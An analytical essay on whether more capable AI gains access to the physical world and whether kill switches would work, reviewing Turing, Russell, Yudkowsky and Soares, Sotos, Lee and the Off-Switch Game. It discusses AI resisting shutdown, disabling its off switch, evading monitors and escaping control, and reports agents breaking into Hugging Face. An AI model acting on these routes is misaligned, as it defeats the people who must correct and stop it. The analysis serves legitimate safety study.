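# Does greater capability give an AI more reliable access to the physical world, and when would a kill switch work?

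## What the question asks: access to the world and disconnection

Many people who hear warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) take comfort in knowing that computers need electricity. If an AI became dangerous, they reason, somebody would cut its power. This reasoning is one form of the kill-switch assumption, which holds that people could stop a dangerous AI by disconnecting it whenever they chose. Critics answer that a sufficiently intelligent system would anticipate the attempt, secure its means of acting on the world and prevent people from disconnecting it.

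The idea of controlling an intelligent machine by cutting its power is nearly as old as the electronic computer. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, raised it in a BBC radio talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, on 15 May 1951. He said that if machines came to think more intelligently than people, we would feel humbled as a species, even if we could keep the machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments". He expected the danger, if it came at all, within the next thousand years, and called it "remote but not astronomically remote". The script of the talk survives but, according to The Aperiodical's *I've re-recorded Alan Turing's "Can Computers Think?" radio broadcasts*, no recording does.

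Turing mentions the switch in half a sentence, granting it for the sake of argument and giving no reason to think it would work or fail. The computer scientist Stuart Russell quotes the passage and adds that Turing did not put much faith in the idea. That reading fits Turing's other talk of that year, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), better than this one. In the other talk, Turing said that the machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, and that people should therefore expect them to take control at some stage.

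The idea that people can always stop an AI came up again in September 2026, when public alarm about AI was high. A new recruit at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had warned that AI could end humanity. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) puts the warning's views on the social network X at 142 million. US President Donald Trump was unworried. Raw Story's *'So striking': Trump's 'little robot' quip amid AI uproar alarms analyst* (2026) transcribes a clip in which he said, "We'll always have something to stop them, right? We'll have a little gear." David Pakman, a liberal commentator, objected that the answer would suit a robot vacuum cleaner.

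That same week Trump gave another assurance, that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, as Basu (2026) reported in *"I am the Hoax Buster"*. Such a president would be the one to use the gear, but a country could have either without the other. Companies can turn off single servers, but according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, the strongest systems run across many computers, and pulling a single plug doesn't stop them.

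### Two claims that can come apart

The critics' reply contains two claims about a system's connections, and they need separate evidence. An interface is anything through which an AI affects the physical world: a network connection, a machine, a robot, a laboratory, a payment or a person. For example, an AI with a payment account can hire a courier to move a parcel across a city.

The access claim is that a more capable AI would more reliably obtain and keep interfaces to the physical world. The disconnection claim is that such an AI would be harder to cut off from power, computers or networks.

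Turing gave an early caution about access in his 1951 talk. He explained that a digital computer is universal in the sense that, with the right program, it can do the work of any rival calculating machine, but it will not replace a bulldozer, a steam engine or a telescope. A better program therefore computes more, but it moves no more earth until somebody connects the computer to a bulldozer or a driver follows its instructions. The access claim concerns whether a very capable system could always arrange one or the other.

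Suppose a firm connects a capable system to its robots, laboratory and bank accounts, and runs it all in one building behind one circuit breaker. As the system improves, the firm may trust it with more interfaces, but the breaker works as well as before. In this case the access claim is true and the disconnection claim is false. Now suppose each more capable version of a system copies itself onto more computers in more countries, but controls nothing beyond those computers, and nobody acts on its messages. Each version is harder to disconnect, but the system's access to the physical world does not increase.

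An AI's access to the world and its ability to avoid disconnection can reinforce each other. An AI with a payment account can rent more computers, and an employee who trusts it may decline to cut it off. The two also call for different countermeasures. Unplugging the network cable leaves the program running but with no way to act, while cutting the power stops the program but does not recall orders it has already sent.

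Both claims are about the effect of greater capability. If a system is hard to stop because nobody kept a record of where it runs, that is evidence against the kill-switch assumption, but it doesn't support the disconnection claim, because a much less capable system in the same position would be just as hard to stop. The kill-switch assumption could therefore be false even if capability made no difference.

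### Capability, reliability and the switch

An AI system's capability is the hardest task it can complete under good conditions, even if it often fails. A system that writes a working control program for a warehouse robot in one try out of ten is capable of writing that program. Reliability is how consistently a system succeeds over repeated tries and changed conditions. A reliable system would write a working program ten times out of ten, and would do so again after someone moved the warehouse shelves.

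Researchers put numbers on this difference with a pair of scores. The first, pass@k, is the chance that a system succeeds at least once in *k* tries. The second, pass^k, is the chance that it succeeds in all *k*. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^k and pass^k = *p*^k.

Over ten tries, a system that succeeds half the time has a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once (pass@k) but only a 0.1% chance of succeeding every time (pass^k). Even a system that succeeds 90% of the time has only a 35% chance of succeeding in all ten tries. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), a study of AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own), found that the two scores diverge in practice and that reliability has not kept pace with capability.

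The access claim depends on both scores. Obtaining an interface may take only one success, so if failures have no consequences, a system can keep trying and pass@k is the relevant score. Keeping an interface is closer to pass^k, because one missed payment or one alarm may end the arrangement. Failures also usually have consequences when people are watching. A system that needs twenty tries to get into a laboratory's ordering system gives the staff up to nineteen chances to notice, which makes pass^k more relevant even to obtaining an interface.

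A kill switch is any mechanism that lets people stop an AI system quickly, from revoking an account to cutting a building's power. Salesforce's MuleSoft division sells one called "Agent Kill Switch". According to Axios, it lets an operator halt an agent and block the credentials (passwords and digital keys) that the agent needs for its work. This kind of switch doesn't shut down any computers.

### A slow program and a fast system

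People who disagree about whether an AI could be unplugged often have different machines in mind. Turing's second talk describes one of these, an imagined learning machine that has no hands or feet and mostly plays games such as chess. It receives remarks through a typewriter keyboard and types its replies. A schoolmaster teaches it, and a mechanic maintains it and may return it to an earlier state if he suspects a fault. Everyone involved knows which machine it is and where it stands, and nothing but the experiment depends on it, so someone could stop it by walking across the room and unplugging it.

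The other machine is a capable model that a company runs from several data centres. Many copies work at once, each taking its next step within seconds, and the customers include banks and hospitals. To stop the model, staff have to find every copy, act before the next steps take effect, and accept what the customers will lose.

Besides being more intelligent, the second system is faster, exists in more copies, and has more people depending on it. Any of these could make a system harder to stop without making it more intelligent, so intelligence may not explain the whole difference.

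The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded the study of control and communication in machines and living things, singled out speed. In January 1960, *Time* magazine quoted him as saying that machines remain open to human criticism in theory, but that the criticism "may be ineffective until a time long after it is relevant". People may lose control simply because they are slow. That May, the journal *Science* published Wiener's paper *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) under a line warning that learning machines may develop unforeseen strategies "at rates that baffle their programmers". The word "unforeseen" concerns the machines' intelligence and "rates" their speed, and Wiener thought both mattered. But the argument about speed doesn't depend on intelligence, because if even a dull program finishes its damage in four seconds, a person who needs a minute to reach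 the switch will be too late.

The statistician Good (1962) observed that if machines communicated tightly enough, it would be "a matter of definition" whether there was one machine or several. The number is less open to definition for someone trying to switch the machines off, since each site that runs a copy has its own power supply and staff. Turing's universality also has a consequence that he did not draw. If any large enough computer can run the program, switching off one computer stops the program there but leaves it intact wherever somebody has stored it.

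Some users depend on AI far more than others. The typical manager in Axios' account uses AI models as a search engine and to improve emails, and could easily give them up, but a hospital that had rebuilt its admissions around a model could not. Dependence can also be political. According to Basu, Trump associates AI with a race with China that America is winning, a building boom in data centres and power plants, and a rising stock market. Anyone who ordered a broad shutdown would put some of that at risk, even if the systems themselves were simple.

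Good evidence on either claim would vary one of these four things and hold the others constant, comparing a more capable model with a less capable one at the same speed, on the same number of machines, and with equally patient customers. Such comparisons are rare, and an incident involving a fast, capable, widely copied system cannot alone show which property caused the problem.

However, capability may lead to the other three. A better model attracts more customers, who pay for more copies and come to rely on them. Capability would then make disconnection harder through these purchases, without any cunning on the system's part. A company could address this by keeping a register of copies, or a hospital by keeping a manual fallback, without anyone having to build a less intelligent model.

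### Motive, ability and human response

Arguments about unplugging an AI also tend to treat three questions as one: whether the AI would want to avoid being stopped, whether it could, and whether people would try to stop it in time. Here "want" means only that the system acts to keep itself running, whether or not it has feelings.

The best-known argument about motive comes from Russell's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), which names "we can always just switch it off" as perhaps the most common response among AI researchers. Russell argues that a machine with an objective will resist being switched off, even without any love of life, because it knows that it would then fail at the objective. The psychologist Steven Pinker and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, both of whom Russell quotes, see no reason to expect this. Pinker says that stories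 of machines deposing their masters project a human, "alpha-male" psychology onto intelligence, and LeCun says that machines will have no instinct of self-preservation unless people build one in. Russell replies that a machine will try to preserve itself even if nobody builds in that instinct, because survival is a step towards almost any goal. His reply is strong for a machine that pursues one fixed objective and understands that it has an off switch, but it applies less to systems that do not work that way.

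Some experts consider a loss of control implausible, while others find it likely enough to worry about, according to a summary of the International AI Safety Report 2026 by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The report treats motive as a separate factor, with loss of control becoming more likely if a system's goals conflict with those of its developers or users.

Whether a system could prevent its own shutdown is a further question, and Russell moves to it very quickly. He writes that a superintelligent system will already have thought of the off switch and taken steps to prevent its use. But to prevent a power cut, the system needs a way to act on the physical world as well as the intelligence to anticipate the cut, so its interfaces matter again. Russell compares trying to switch such a system off to trying to beat AlphaGo, the champion Go program, by putting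 stones on the right squares. In Go, both players have the same kind of move, whereas a person at the circuit breaker has a move that the system may lack. The comparison holds only if the system has already obtained its own ways to act in the physical world.

The third question concerns the people who would stop the system, who can fail even when it has neither the motive nor the means to resist. Acting at what Turing called "strategic moments" requires somebody to recognize when one has come. OpenAI rewrote its procedures after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Axios reports that under the new rules, an AI monitor alerts staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous, and the staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says this monitoring would have paged its security team more than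 a day before the break-in. Half an hour is quick against an attack that takes days to build, but an agent that issues one command a second gets through 1,800 commands in that time.

A kill switch also depends on someone or something detecting the misconduct. In a risk report on its earlier model Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested its monitoring against 40 simulated attacks designed for the purpose, with ten trials of each. The monitor caught 20 attacks (50%) at least once, but only eight (20%) in all ten trials, so the gap between pass@k and pass^k appears in monitoring too. Even a perfect switch would not have been used against the other 20 attacks if it relied on this monitor. Real misconduct may be easier to spot than attacks built to test a monitor, and staff may notice what software misses. Even then, somebody has to believe the alarm, and according to Basu, Trump has dismissed fears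 of an AI takeover as a hoax.

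## Arguments over whether intelligence brings access to the physical world

Russell's comparison with AlphaGo leaves open how a machine that starts with nothing but intelligence would obtain a move in the physical world. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, try to answer this in the book's online resources. An AI isn't really trapped on its owner's servers, they write in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, as long as it can talk to users or reach the internet. Their argument for the access claim, much of which Russell shares, comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

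1. Many interfaces to the physical world already exist.
2. People and software guard them.
3. People and software have weaknesses.
4. A more capable system finds more of those weaknesses.

Therefore, a more capable system would obtain interfaces more reliably.

The argument leaves motive aside, as does the writer Holden Karnofsky in *AI could defeat all of us combined* (Cold Takes), where he asks whether an attack by AIs could succeed before asking why they would attack.

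### The case for each premise

Yudkowsky and Soares support premise 1 by listing ways an AI could act in the physical world. It could pay people, trick them or ask for their help, much as crime bosses have run their empires from prison. It could use the internet to do whatever a remote worker does. It could take over robots, or it might need only a couple of helpers who work in a laboratory.

Companies give AI many of these interfaces, so it doesn't have to break in. Yudkowsky and Soares recall in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?* that fifteen years ago, sceptics expected developers to isolate any advanced AI and let only trained gatekeepers talk to it. Developers now connect their models to email, calendars and the web, because a model that can use them earns more. Yudkowsky and Soares think that isolation would fail anyway. Even if the AI could talk to only one person, Alice,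 it could affect the world through her if she built the inventions it described without fully understanding them. If nobody let the AI affect anything, it would be safe but useless.

That dilemma is less stark than they suggest. Alice can ask only for things she can check, such as a mathematical proof that a separate program verifies, and turn down anything else. She would still get some use out of the AI, though less than if she accepted everything.

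Russell has recently emphasized speech as a route to power. According to Koch's *Germansplaining* (2026), he told a conference in Munich that history's dictators had no laser eyes for frying armies but "achieved power through speech", and that AI already speaks to billions of people.

Some evidence suggests that people respond to what AI systems tell them. Yudkowsky and Soares note that when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, many users demanded it back, although the model had done no more than habitually flatter them. Another language model brought hundreds of people to a Halloween parade that did not exist. These cases support premises 1 and 3 but do little to support premise 4, because if a fairly weak model can fill a street by accident, doing so doesn't take much capability. Moreover, the GPT-4o users could only petition OpenAI, which still decided whether to bring the model back.

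Yudkowsky also recalls winning $20 in a private chat where he played an AI and talked the other player, the gatekeeper, into letting him out. This single game, with a small stake and a human persuader, is some evidence that a gatekeeper can give in, but it doesn't show how the odds change with the AI's capability.

Premise 4 therefore rests mostly on extrapolation, and it leaves out the fact that guards change too. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) expresses this as a "capability-control gap",

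G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t),

where C_AI stands for the consequential things AI systems can do at time *t*, and C_control for the combined ability of developers, governments and others to understand, monitor and interrupt them. The quantities are schematic, and nobody has a common unit for them. The subtraction still makes a useful point, which is that a rise in C_AI settles nothing until one knows what happened to C_control. If a bank uses a new model to find and repair the faults in its payment system before an attacker arrives, the attacker gains less from having the same model. Software is easier to repair in this way than people are.

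None of the four premises covers keeping an interface, which is the other half of the access claim.

### Sotos on where the danger lies

John Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, thinks the whole debate concentrates on the wrong component. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (Sotos, 2021) separates a "central system", which has some degree of intelligence, from the "peripheral systems" through which it changes the world. Peripheral systems include weapons, laboratories, and words, which can move people to act. Sotos argues that a superintelligence that could neither move nor speak, like a patient doctors call "locked-in", could harm nobody.

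Sotos places the danger in the peripheral systems. An asteroid has no intelligence but could still end civilization. Joseph Stalin was not a superintelligence, but with the Soviet security apparatus at his command he could kill a million people in 1937 and 1938. Sotos remarks that the same brain in Switzerland could not have done so. The example qualifies Russell's remark about dictators, because a dictator's speech moves an army only if the army obeys. It does not refute premise 4, however, because Stalin had to outmanoeuvre other ambitious men to gain control of the security apparatus, and that took ability.

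Sotos adds that a new superintelligence would start with only the peripheral systems that already exist. It could design others, but they would take time to build. If its plan required radio transmitters every thousand feet across the world, it could not build them all instantly, however intelligent it was. Sotos calls this delay a "vulnerability window", during which people could still thwart the plan.

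Yudkowsky and Soares concede part of this in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, with a shopping trip as their example. The trip takes three hours, two of them on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the hour in the shop remains, so the trip takes 72 minutes and is only 2.5 times faster. In general, if a fraction *f* of a job speeds up by a factor *s*, the whole job speeds up by

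1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*),

which can never exceed 1/(1 − *f*). With *f* at two thirds, even an instant journey would make the trip only three times faster.

They answer that intelligence also shortens the time that physical work takes. A better thinker can replace some experiments with simulation, run others in parallel and draw more from old data, as Einstein did when he found support for general relativity in the known orbit of Mercury. This argument is persuasive when the obstacle is a lack of knowledge. It is less persuasive for Sotos's transmitters, which somebody has to manufacture and install.

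Sotos then tries to calculate how much danger a superintelligence would add. Suppose *N* people can each end civilization, acting independently, and each does so with a small probability *P* in any year. The median time until one of them succeeds is roughly

T ≈ ln 2 / (*N* × *P*).

With 3,000 such people and a *P* of one in a million, T is 231 years. Adding a superintelligence with the same *P* raises *N* to 3,001 and shortens T by 28 days. With 30,000 people to begin with, it shortens T by less than seven hours. Sotos concludes that society should first secure the dangerous peripheral systems and what he calls "savants", which are programs that far exceed people at one or a few tasks and that malicious people could use long before any superintelligence exists.

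The result depends heavily on the superintelligence being about as dangerous as one person. Sotos also considers a murderous one with a *P* of 5% a year, equivalent to 50,000 ordinary people. In his formula, adding it to the original 3,000 people cuts the median from 231 years to about 13. The effect is small only if very many people can already end civilization. With 180,000 of them, a number Sotos also tries, the median falls from 3.8 years to about three. He thinks that such numbers are closer than murderous software is. That is a claim about the spread of dangerous knowledge among people, and whether it is right doesn't depend on what AI turns out to be able to do.

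Sotos fully accepts premise 1, the access claim. He assumes that a superintelligence would be able to use several destructive peripheral systems from the moment it appeared. He advises limiting what those systems can do, no matter who controls them, which would help even if premise 4 were true.

### Lee on people, capital and factories

In Understanding AI's *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats* (May 2023), the journalist Timothy B. Lee argues that getting into a computer is far from running an industry. He finds it plausible that AI will come to outthink people, but he argues that controlling the world also takes manpower, infrastructure and natural resources, and that a rogue AI would begin with none of them.

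Lee's main example is the physicist Leo Szilard, who saw in 1939 that nuclear fission could power a new kind of bomb. To alert President Franklin Roosevelt, he composed a letter that went out under Albert Einstein's signature. The project that followed employed tens of thousands of people and cost billions of dollars. When the bombs were ready, President Harry Truman, not the physicists, decided how to use them. Lee thinks an AI that thought of a comparable weapon would also need many skilled engineers, a great deal of capital and large production facilities.

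Szilard's story partly supports both sides. He helped get a government to act with one letter and a famous signature, which suggests that speech can open very large interfaces. But he then had no control over the result, which suggests that keeping an interface of that size is much harder than obtaining it.

Lee doubts that an AI could recruit helpers. Lee argues that people trust old friends more than strangers and find conversation in person more persuasive than email, and that an AI would need co-conspirators who kept a secret from their families for months or years. That requirement seems too strict, because a contractor who makes a part for a paying customer has no secret to keep. But the number of helpers matters a good deal. If each has a 1% chance of alerting somebody, independently of the rest, fifty helpers would all stay quiet about 61% of the time, and a thousand would all stay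 quiet about once in 23,000 attempts. So a plan that needs a few people in one building could escape notice even though a secret project on the scale of the Manhattan Project could not.

Lee also argues that an AI would depend on people for maintenance. If everyone at Google, Amazon, AT&T and Verizon died, he writes, the internet would soon stop working, and so would any AI that depended on it. In 2023 he knew of few if any robots that could mend overhead power lines or replace failing servers, and robots also need people to repair them. He expects any AI takeover to take decades, which would give people time to change course.

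In *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization before it could be dangerous?*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer objections of this kind. People take decades to raise and train, whereas a company can copy a trained AI onto as many computers as it has. They estimate that about 200,000 instances of OpenAI's GPT-5 were running at any given time in August 2025. An AI could also use the infrastructure people have already built until it had something better.

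Copying a model deals well with Lee's shortage of skilled minds, but not with the shortage of physical labor, since even 200,000 more instances would not add an electrician. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to get that labor by persuading people and using existing machines. They believe that software holds today's robots back more than hardware does. If so, a more capable AI could turn its capability into physical work fairly quickly, but not if the main limits are dexterity and repair, as Lee suggests. Settling this question takes robotics research, not just reasoning about intelligence. An AI that relies on human infrastructure also depends on people during the period when they might still withdraw their help.

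Lee proposes keeping people in control of the physical world, for instance by running power plants' computers on networks with no connection to the internet. He lists three serious attacks on physical systems over 15 years: a computer worm that slowed Iran's nuclear programme in 2010, an attack that cut off power to about 200,000 Ukrainians in 2015, and one that closed an American fuel pipeline for a few days in 2021. Even if AI made such attacks 100 times more common and ten times more damaging, he writes, they would be a nuisance and not a threat to humanity's existence.

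His multiplication gives about twenty attacks a year, and an attack ten times the size of the Ukrainian one would leave two million people without power. That is more than a "nuisance", but still far from a takeover. Ukrainian workers restored the power within hours by bypassing the computers, so they had lost control of the software but not of the grid. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) makes the general point that people hold control at several levels and can lose it at a lower level while keeping it at a higher one.

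### Capability and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, generalize this kind of objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They divide what people loosely call intelligence into capability and power, and define power as "the ability to modify one's environment" (quoted in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which disputes the passage). According to dkalish's *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, people who fear superintelligence assume that more capable models are almost bound to become more powerful. Narayanan and Kapoor do not assume this, and they look for safety in the institutions and rules that lie between capability and power. They expect control to remain mostly with people and organizations (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025) and a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI.

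A model has more power when a company gives it a purchasing account than when it gives it a chat window, even though its capability is the same. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) allows for this by treating the system's capabilities and an enabling deployment environment as separate conditions for losing control.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, answers the complaint that intelligence is too vague to compare by pointing to extreme cases. Nobody can say whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly smarter than a tree shrew. This does not show that capability becomes power, since Mozart alone in a forest would still have had to find food. Russell makes a better case with chimpanzees, which survive only because people allow it. Lee replies that one modern human sent back 100,000 years would probably not come to dominate a Neanderthal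 tribe. Comparisons between species mix up individual intelligence with what large societies have built.

A better argument from the AI Futures Project is that people will hand over power voluntarily, and that the boldest users will determine how quickly this happens. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to stay slow wherever errors can do serious harm. The project counters with a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and with contracts worth $800 million that the US Defense Department signed with four AI companies in 2025. But doctors who consult ChatGPT have not handed it control, because a doctor still signs the prescription. How much this protects patients depends on how often doctors overrule the model.

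The two camps make opposite predictions about persuasion. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interest, which in effect denies premise 4 for human guards. The AI Futures Project sees no reason for the limit to lie exactly at the human level, since exceptional people have repeatedly surpassed the previous best. That makes it likely that persuasion can improve beyond the best human's, but doesn't indicate by how much. An AI might not need superhuman persuasion anyway, since many guards will open a door for ordinary payment without feeling that they are acting against their own interest.

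### The checkpoints argument

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct from popular writing a "Checkpoints for Intervention Argument", which holds that if people grant AI its power, they should have several chances to withhold it. In Steven Pinker's version, the way to deal with a malevolent, tamperproof doomsday computer is not to build one. Blake Richards and colleagues argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would want to preserve people because it would need them to supply its energy and chips, unless the economy had become fully automated. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice an AI trying to exterminate them and turn the computers off. By 2023 he was warning of existential risk himself, mainly from malicious use.

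In the reconstruction, a superintelligence has to pass several checkpoints before it can threaten humanity. People must build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the economy, grant it access to weapons of mass destruction, and fail to shut it down. People can intervene at each checkpoint, so they can prevent the catastrophe.

Swoboda and colleagues reject the four checkpoints that come after building, arguing that anyone who relies on them underestimates a superintelligence. They follow the philosopher Nick Bostrom in defining superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest", and infer that such a system would excel at planning, persuasion and finding flaws in software. This inference supports their case more strongly at some checkpoints than at others.

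On resources, they reply that a superintelligence could make money in financial markets and influence public opinion. Skill at trading does follow from the definition of superintelligence. But an AI that buys electricity still depends on the people who run the power stations, so the reply doesn't address the dependence that Richards and colleagues were writing about.

They give no separate reason for thinking that a superintelligence could do without an automated economy. The closest they come is to remark that it could manipulate existing economic systems, which leaves open who or what would do the physical work.

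They say that the system could break into a weapon's controls without anybody granting access. Whether it could depends on how those controls are built and whether they are connected to any network. Sotos points out that the United States has worked for decades on safeguards against an unauthorized nuclear launch, and that these safeguards, though flawed, have so far prevented one.

They reply that a superintelligence would foresee a shutdown attempt, keep copies of itself in many places, and embed itself so deeply in power grids and finance that switching it off would do great damage. Yudkowsky and Soares add in *Can we just pull the plug?* that companies are reluctant to turn off a source of revenue. Foresight follows from the definition of superintelligence, but copies need suitable computers, and people have to adopt a system before society comes to depend on it.

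Premise 4 thus follows from the definition, as does the system's ability to exploit the weaknesses of anyone it can talk to. The definition does not establish what wires, robots or spare computers the system could use. Swoboda and colleagues are suitably cautious, writing that a superintelligence "could", "might" or "is likely to" get past each obstacle. They show that the checkpoints argument fails as a proof of safety, because having an opportunity to intervene does not mean that an intervention would work. This does not establish that a superintelligence would get past the checkpoints.

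The checkpoints argument assumes a superintelligence for the sake of discussion, so its critics may use the definition of superintelligence too. The result then applies only to systems that meet that definition. It has little bearing on the kind of comparison the access claim depends on, such as between today's best model and a somewhat better one.

It also matters whether the checkpoints fail together. If a system has to pass all four and has an 80% chance at each, it gets through 41% of the time when the chances are independent. If one ability, such as persuasion, gets it past all four, the figure could be close to 80%. People who are reassured by multiple safeguards assume something like independence, and their critics assume a common cause, usually without saying so.

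Swoboda and colleagues see more promise in the decision whether to build a superintelligence, but they doubt that people would recognize a dangerous system in time or agree to stop. They cite as evidence the Future of Life Institute's 2023 call for a six-month pause, which no leading laboratory joined. This is the strongest part of their case because it rests on how people behaved and does not depend on Bostrom's definition.

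### What observations would bear on the premises

A Lawfare review of the book says that one question Yudkowsky and Soares leave open is whether a misaligned AI would actually succeed in overthrowing humanity. Much of this question can be investigated, because all four premises of the access argument are empirical, as long as "more capable" isn't defined as "better at getting past guards", which would make premise 4 trivially true.

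To test premise 1, researchers could list which machines, laboratories and payment systems software can operate with nobody on site, and which need a person to do something such as load a sample or turn a key. The list would also bear on premise 2, because it would include interfaces protected by the lack of a physical connection rather than by a person or a program.

To assess premise 3, we need to know how often authorized testers get past the guards of real facilities, and whether that rate falls after the owners make repairs. Existing break-ins show that weaknesses exist, but not whether repairs would eventually eliminate them.

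To test premise 4, researchers would set a weaker and a stronger model against the same guards on equal terms and count both successes and alarms. They would then repeat the test after the defenders had used the stronger model to improve their guards. If the stronger model's advantage disappeared in the second round, premise 4 could be true even though the access claim was false.

Addressing Lee's objection requires a different kind of estimate. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* suggests choosing one specific technology, stating what the AI has to work with, including its physical actuators, and estimating how much time or resources the work would take. Epoch AI gives interstellar probes as its example, but a replacement transformer for a data centre would be closer to Lee's point about upkeep. The estimate would have to include how many people the work needs and how many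 of them would continue once they learned that the customer was an AI.

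## Formal models of an agent with an off switch

Russell argues that a machine with a goal will resist being switched off because that would stop it from achieving the goal. Researchers have expressed this argument mathematically in several ways since about 2015. In most of their models, the machine can disable its own off switch, and the question is when it would do better, by its own measure of success, to leave the switch alone.

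### The Off-Switch Game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, presents the best-known of these models, a game between a robot and a human. The robot has a plan whose value to the human is *U*, which is negative if the plan would harm her. The robot's only aim is to produce as much value for her as it can, but it doesn't know *U* and has to work with probabilities. The human knows whether she wants the plan, though she couldn't write out all her preferences for the robot.

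The robot moves first and has three choices:

1. It can act, bypassing the human, who then receives *U*.
2. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
3. It can defer, which means proposing the plan and waiting. If she lets the plan go ahead, she receives *U*. If she switches the robot off, she receives 0.

A rational human lets the plan go ahead whenever *U* is zero or more. By deferring, the robot keeps the good outcomes and avoids the bad ones. Its gain over the better of the other two choices is

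Δ = E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0),

where E stands for the average over everything the robot considers possible. Δ is never negative, and it is above zero whenever the robot thinks that the plan might be good but might also be bad. This holds even if the robot is 99% sure of its plan, because asking costs nothing and the human stops the plan only when stopping it helps her.

The result depends on both the robot's uncertainty and the human's judgement. If the human pressed the switch at random, the robot would learn nothing about *U* from the press and would gain nothing by waiting. A robot certain of *U* would have nothing to learn from the human and would defer only to one who never erred. Russell's original argument therefore still holds for a machine that is sure of its goal and deals with fallible people.

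Sometimes people would want the machine to ignore the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. Because the car knows what it should do and the toddler does not, it would be irresponsible for the car to offer the child an off switch.

### Capability in a worked example

Suppose the robot thinks its plan has a 90% chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 10% chance of being worth −20. Acting is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 on average. If the human never errs, she approves the plan if it is good and stops it if it is bad, so deferring to her is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9 on average.

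Now suppose that she judges wrongly with probability *e*, whichever kind of plan it is. Deferring is then worth

0.9 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.1 × 20 × *e* = 9 − 11*e*.

This is more than 7 only while *e* is below 2/11, or about 0.18.

Greater capability could push *e* above that limit. A person who checks a delivery route may be wrong one time in twenty, but the same person judging a new chemical process with a thousand steps may do little better than chance. At *e* = 0.5, deferring is worth only 3.5. Her mistaken vetoes of good plans account for 9*e* of the 11*e* loss, so a robot that shares her interests would bypass her mainly to avoid those vetoes.

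Capability could also reduce what the robot has to gain by asking. As it learns what the human wants, it proposes fewer bad plans, and its margin for her mistakes shrinks:

| Chance that the plan is bad | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Error rate below which deferring wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.0 | 9.0 | 18% |
| 5% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 1% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

Little is lost when the robot stops asking if its confidence is justified, but misplaced confidence is dangerous. Suppose the robot estimates a 1% chance that its plan is bad when the true chance is 10%, and the human errs 5% of the time. The robot acts without asking and produces 7 on average, although deferring would have produced 8.45.

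Designers can't solve this by making the robot as unsure as possible about what people want, because it would then be useless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in simulations that uncertainty reduced the robot's usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from. This suggests that keeping a machine willing to defer gets harder as its decisions become more complex.

However, a more capable machine may also explain its plans better. If an explanation cuts the human's error rate from 50% to 5%, the value of deferring rises from 3.5 to 8.45, which exceeds the value of acting, 7, so the robot should ask. Whether capability strengthens or weakens the case for deferring then depends on whether explanations improve as fast as plans become harder to follow. If an explanation is so persuasive that the human approves everything, deferring is worth exactly 7, the same as acting. The robot then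 has no reason to disable the switch, but the switch gives no protection because the human never uses it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues express the same balance in a general formula. They let the robot's beliefs about *U* follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and write π(*U*) for the probability that the human allows a plan of value *U*. Then

Δ = σ² E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| Pr(*C*),

where π′ measures how sharply her approval rises with the plan's value, and *C* is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. Uncertainty and good judgement make deferring more attractive, while frequent overruling of a confident robot makes it less so. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, extended the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and found that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

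### Private knowledge and misleading answers

Even someone who judges perfectly may lack facts that the machine has. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, study this situation while keeping the human rational and the goal shared. In their main example, a person asks an AI assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has code that works on only one version, and only the assistant knows which. The four combinations are equally likely:

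| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

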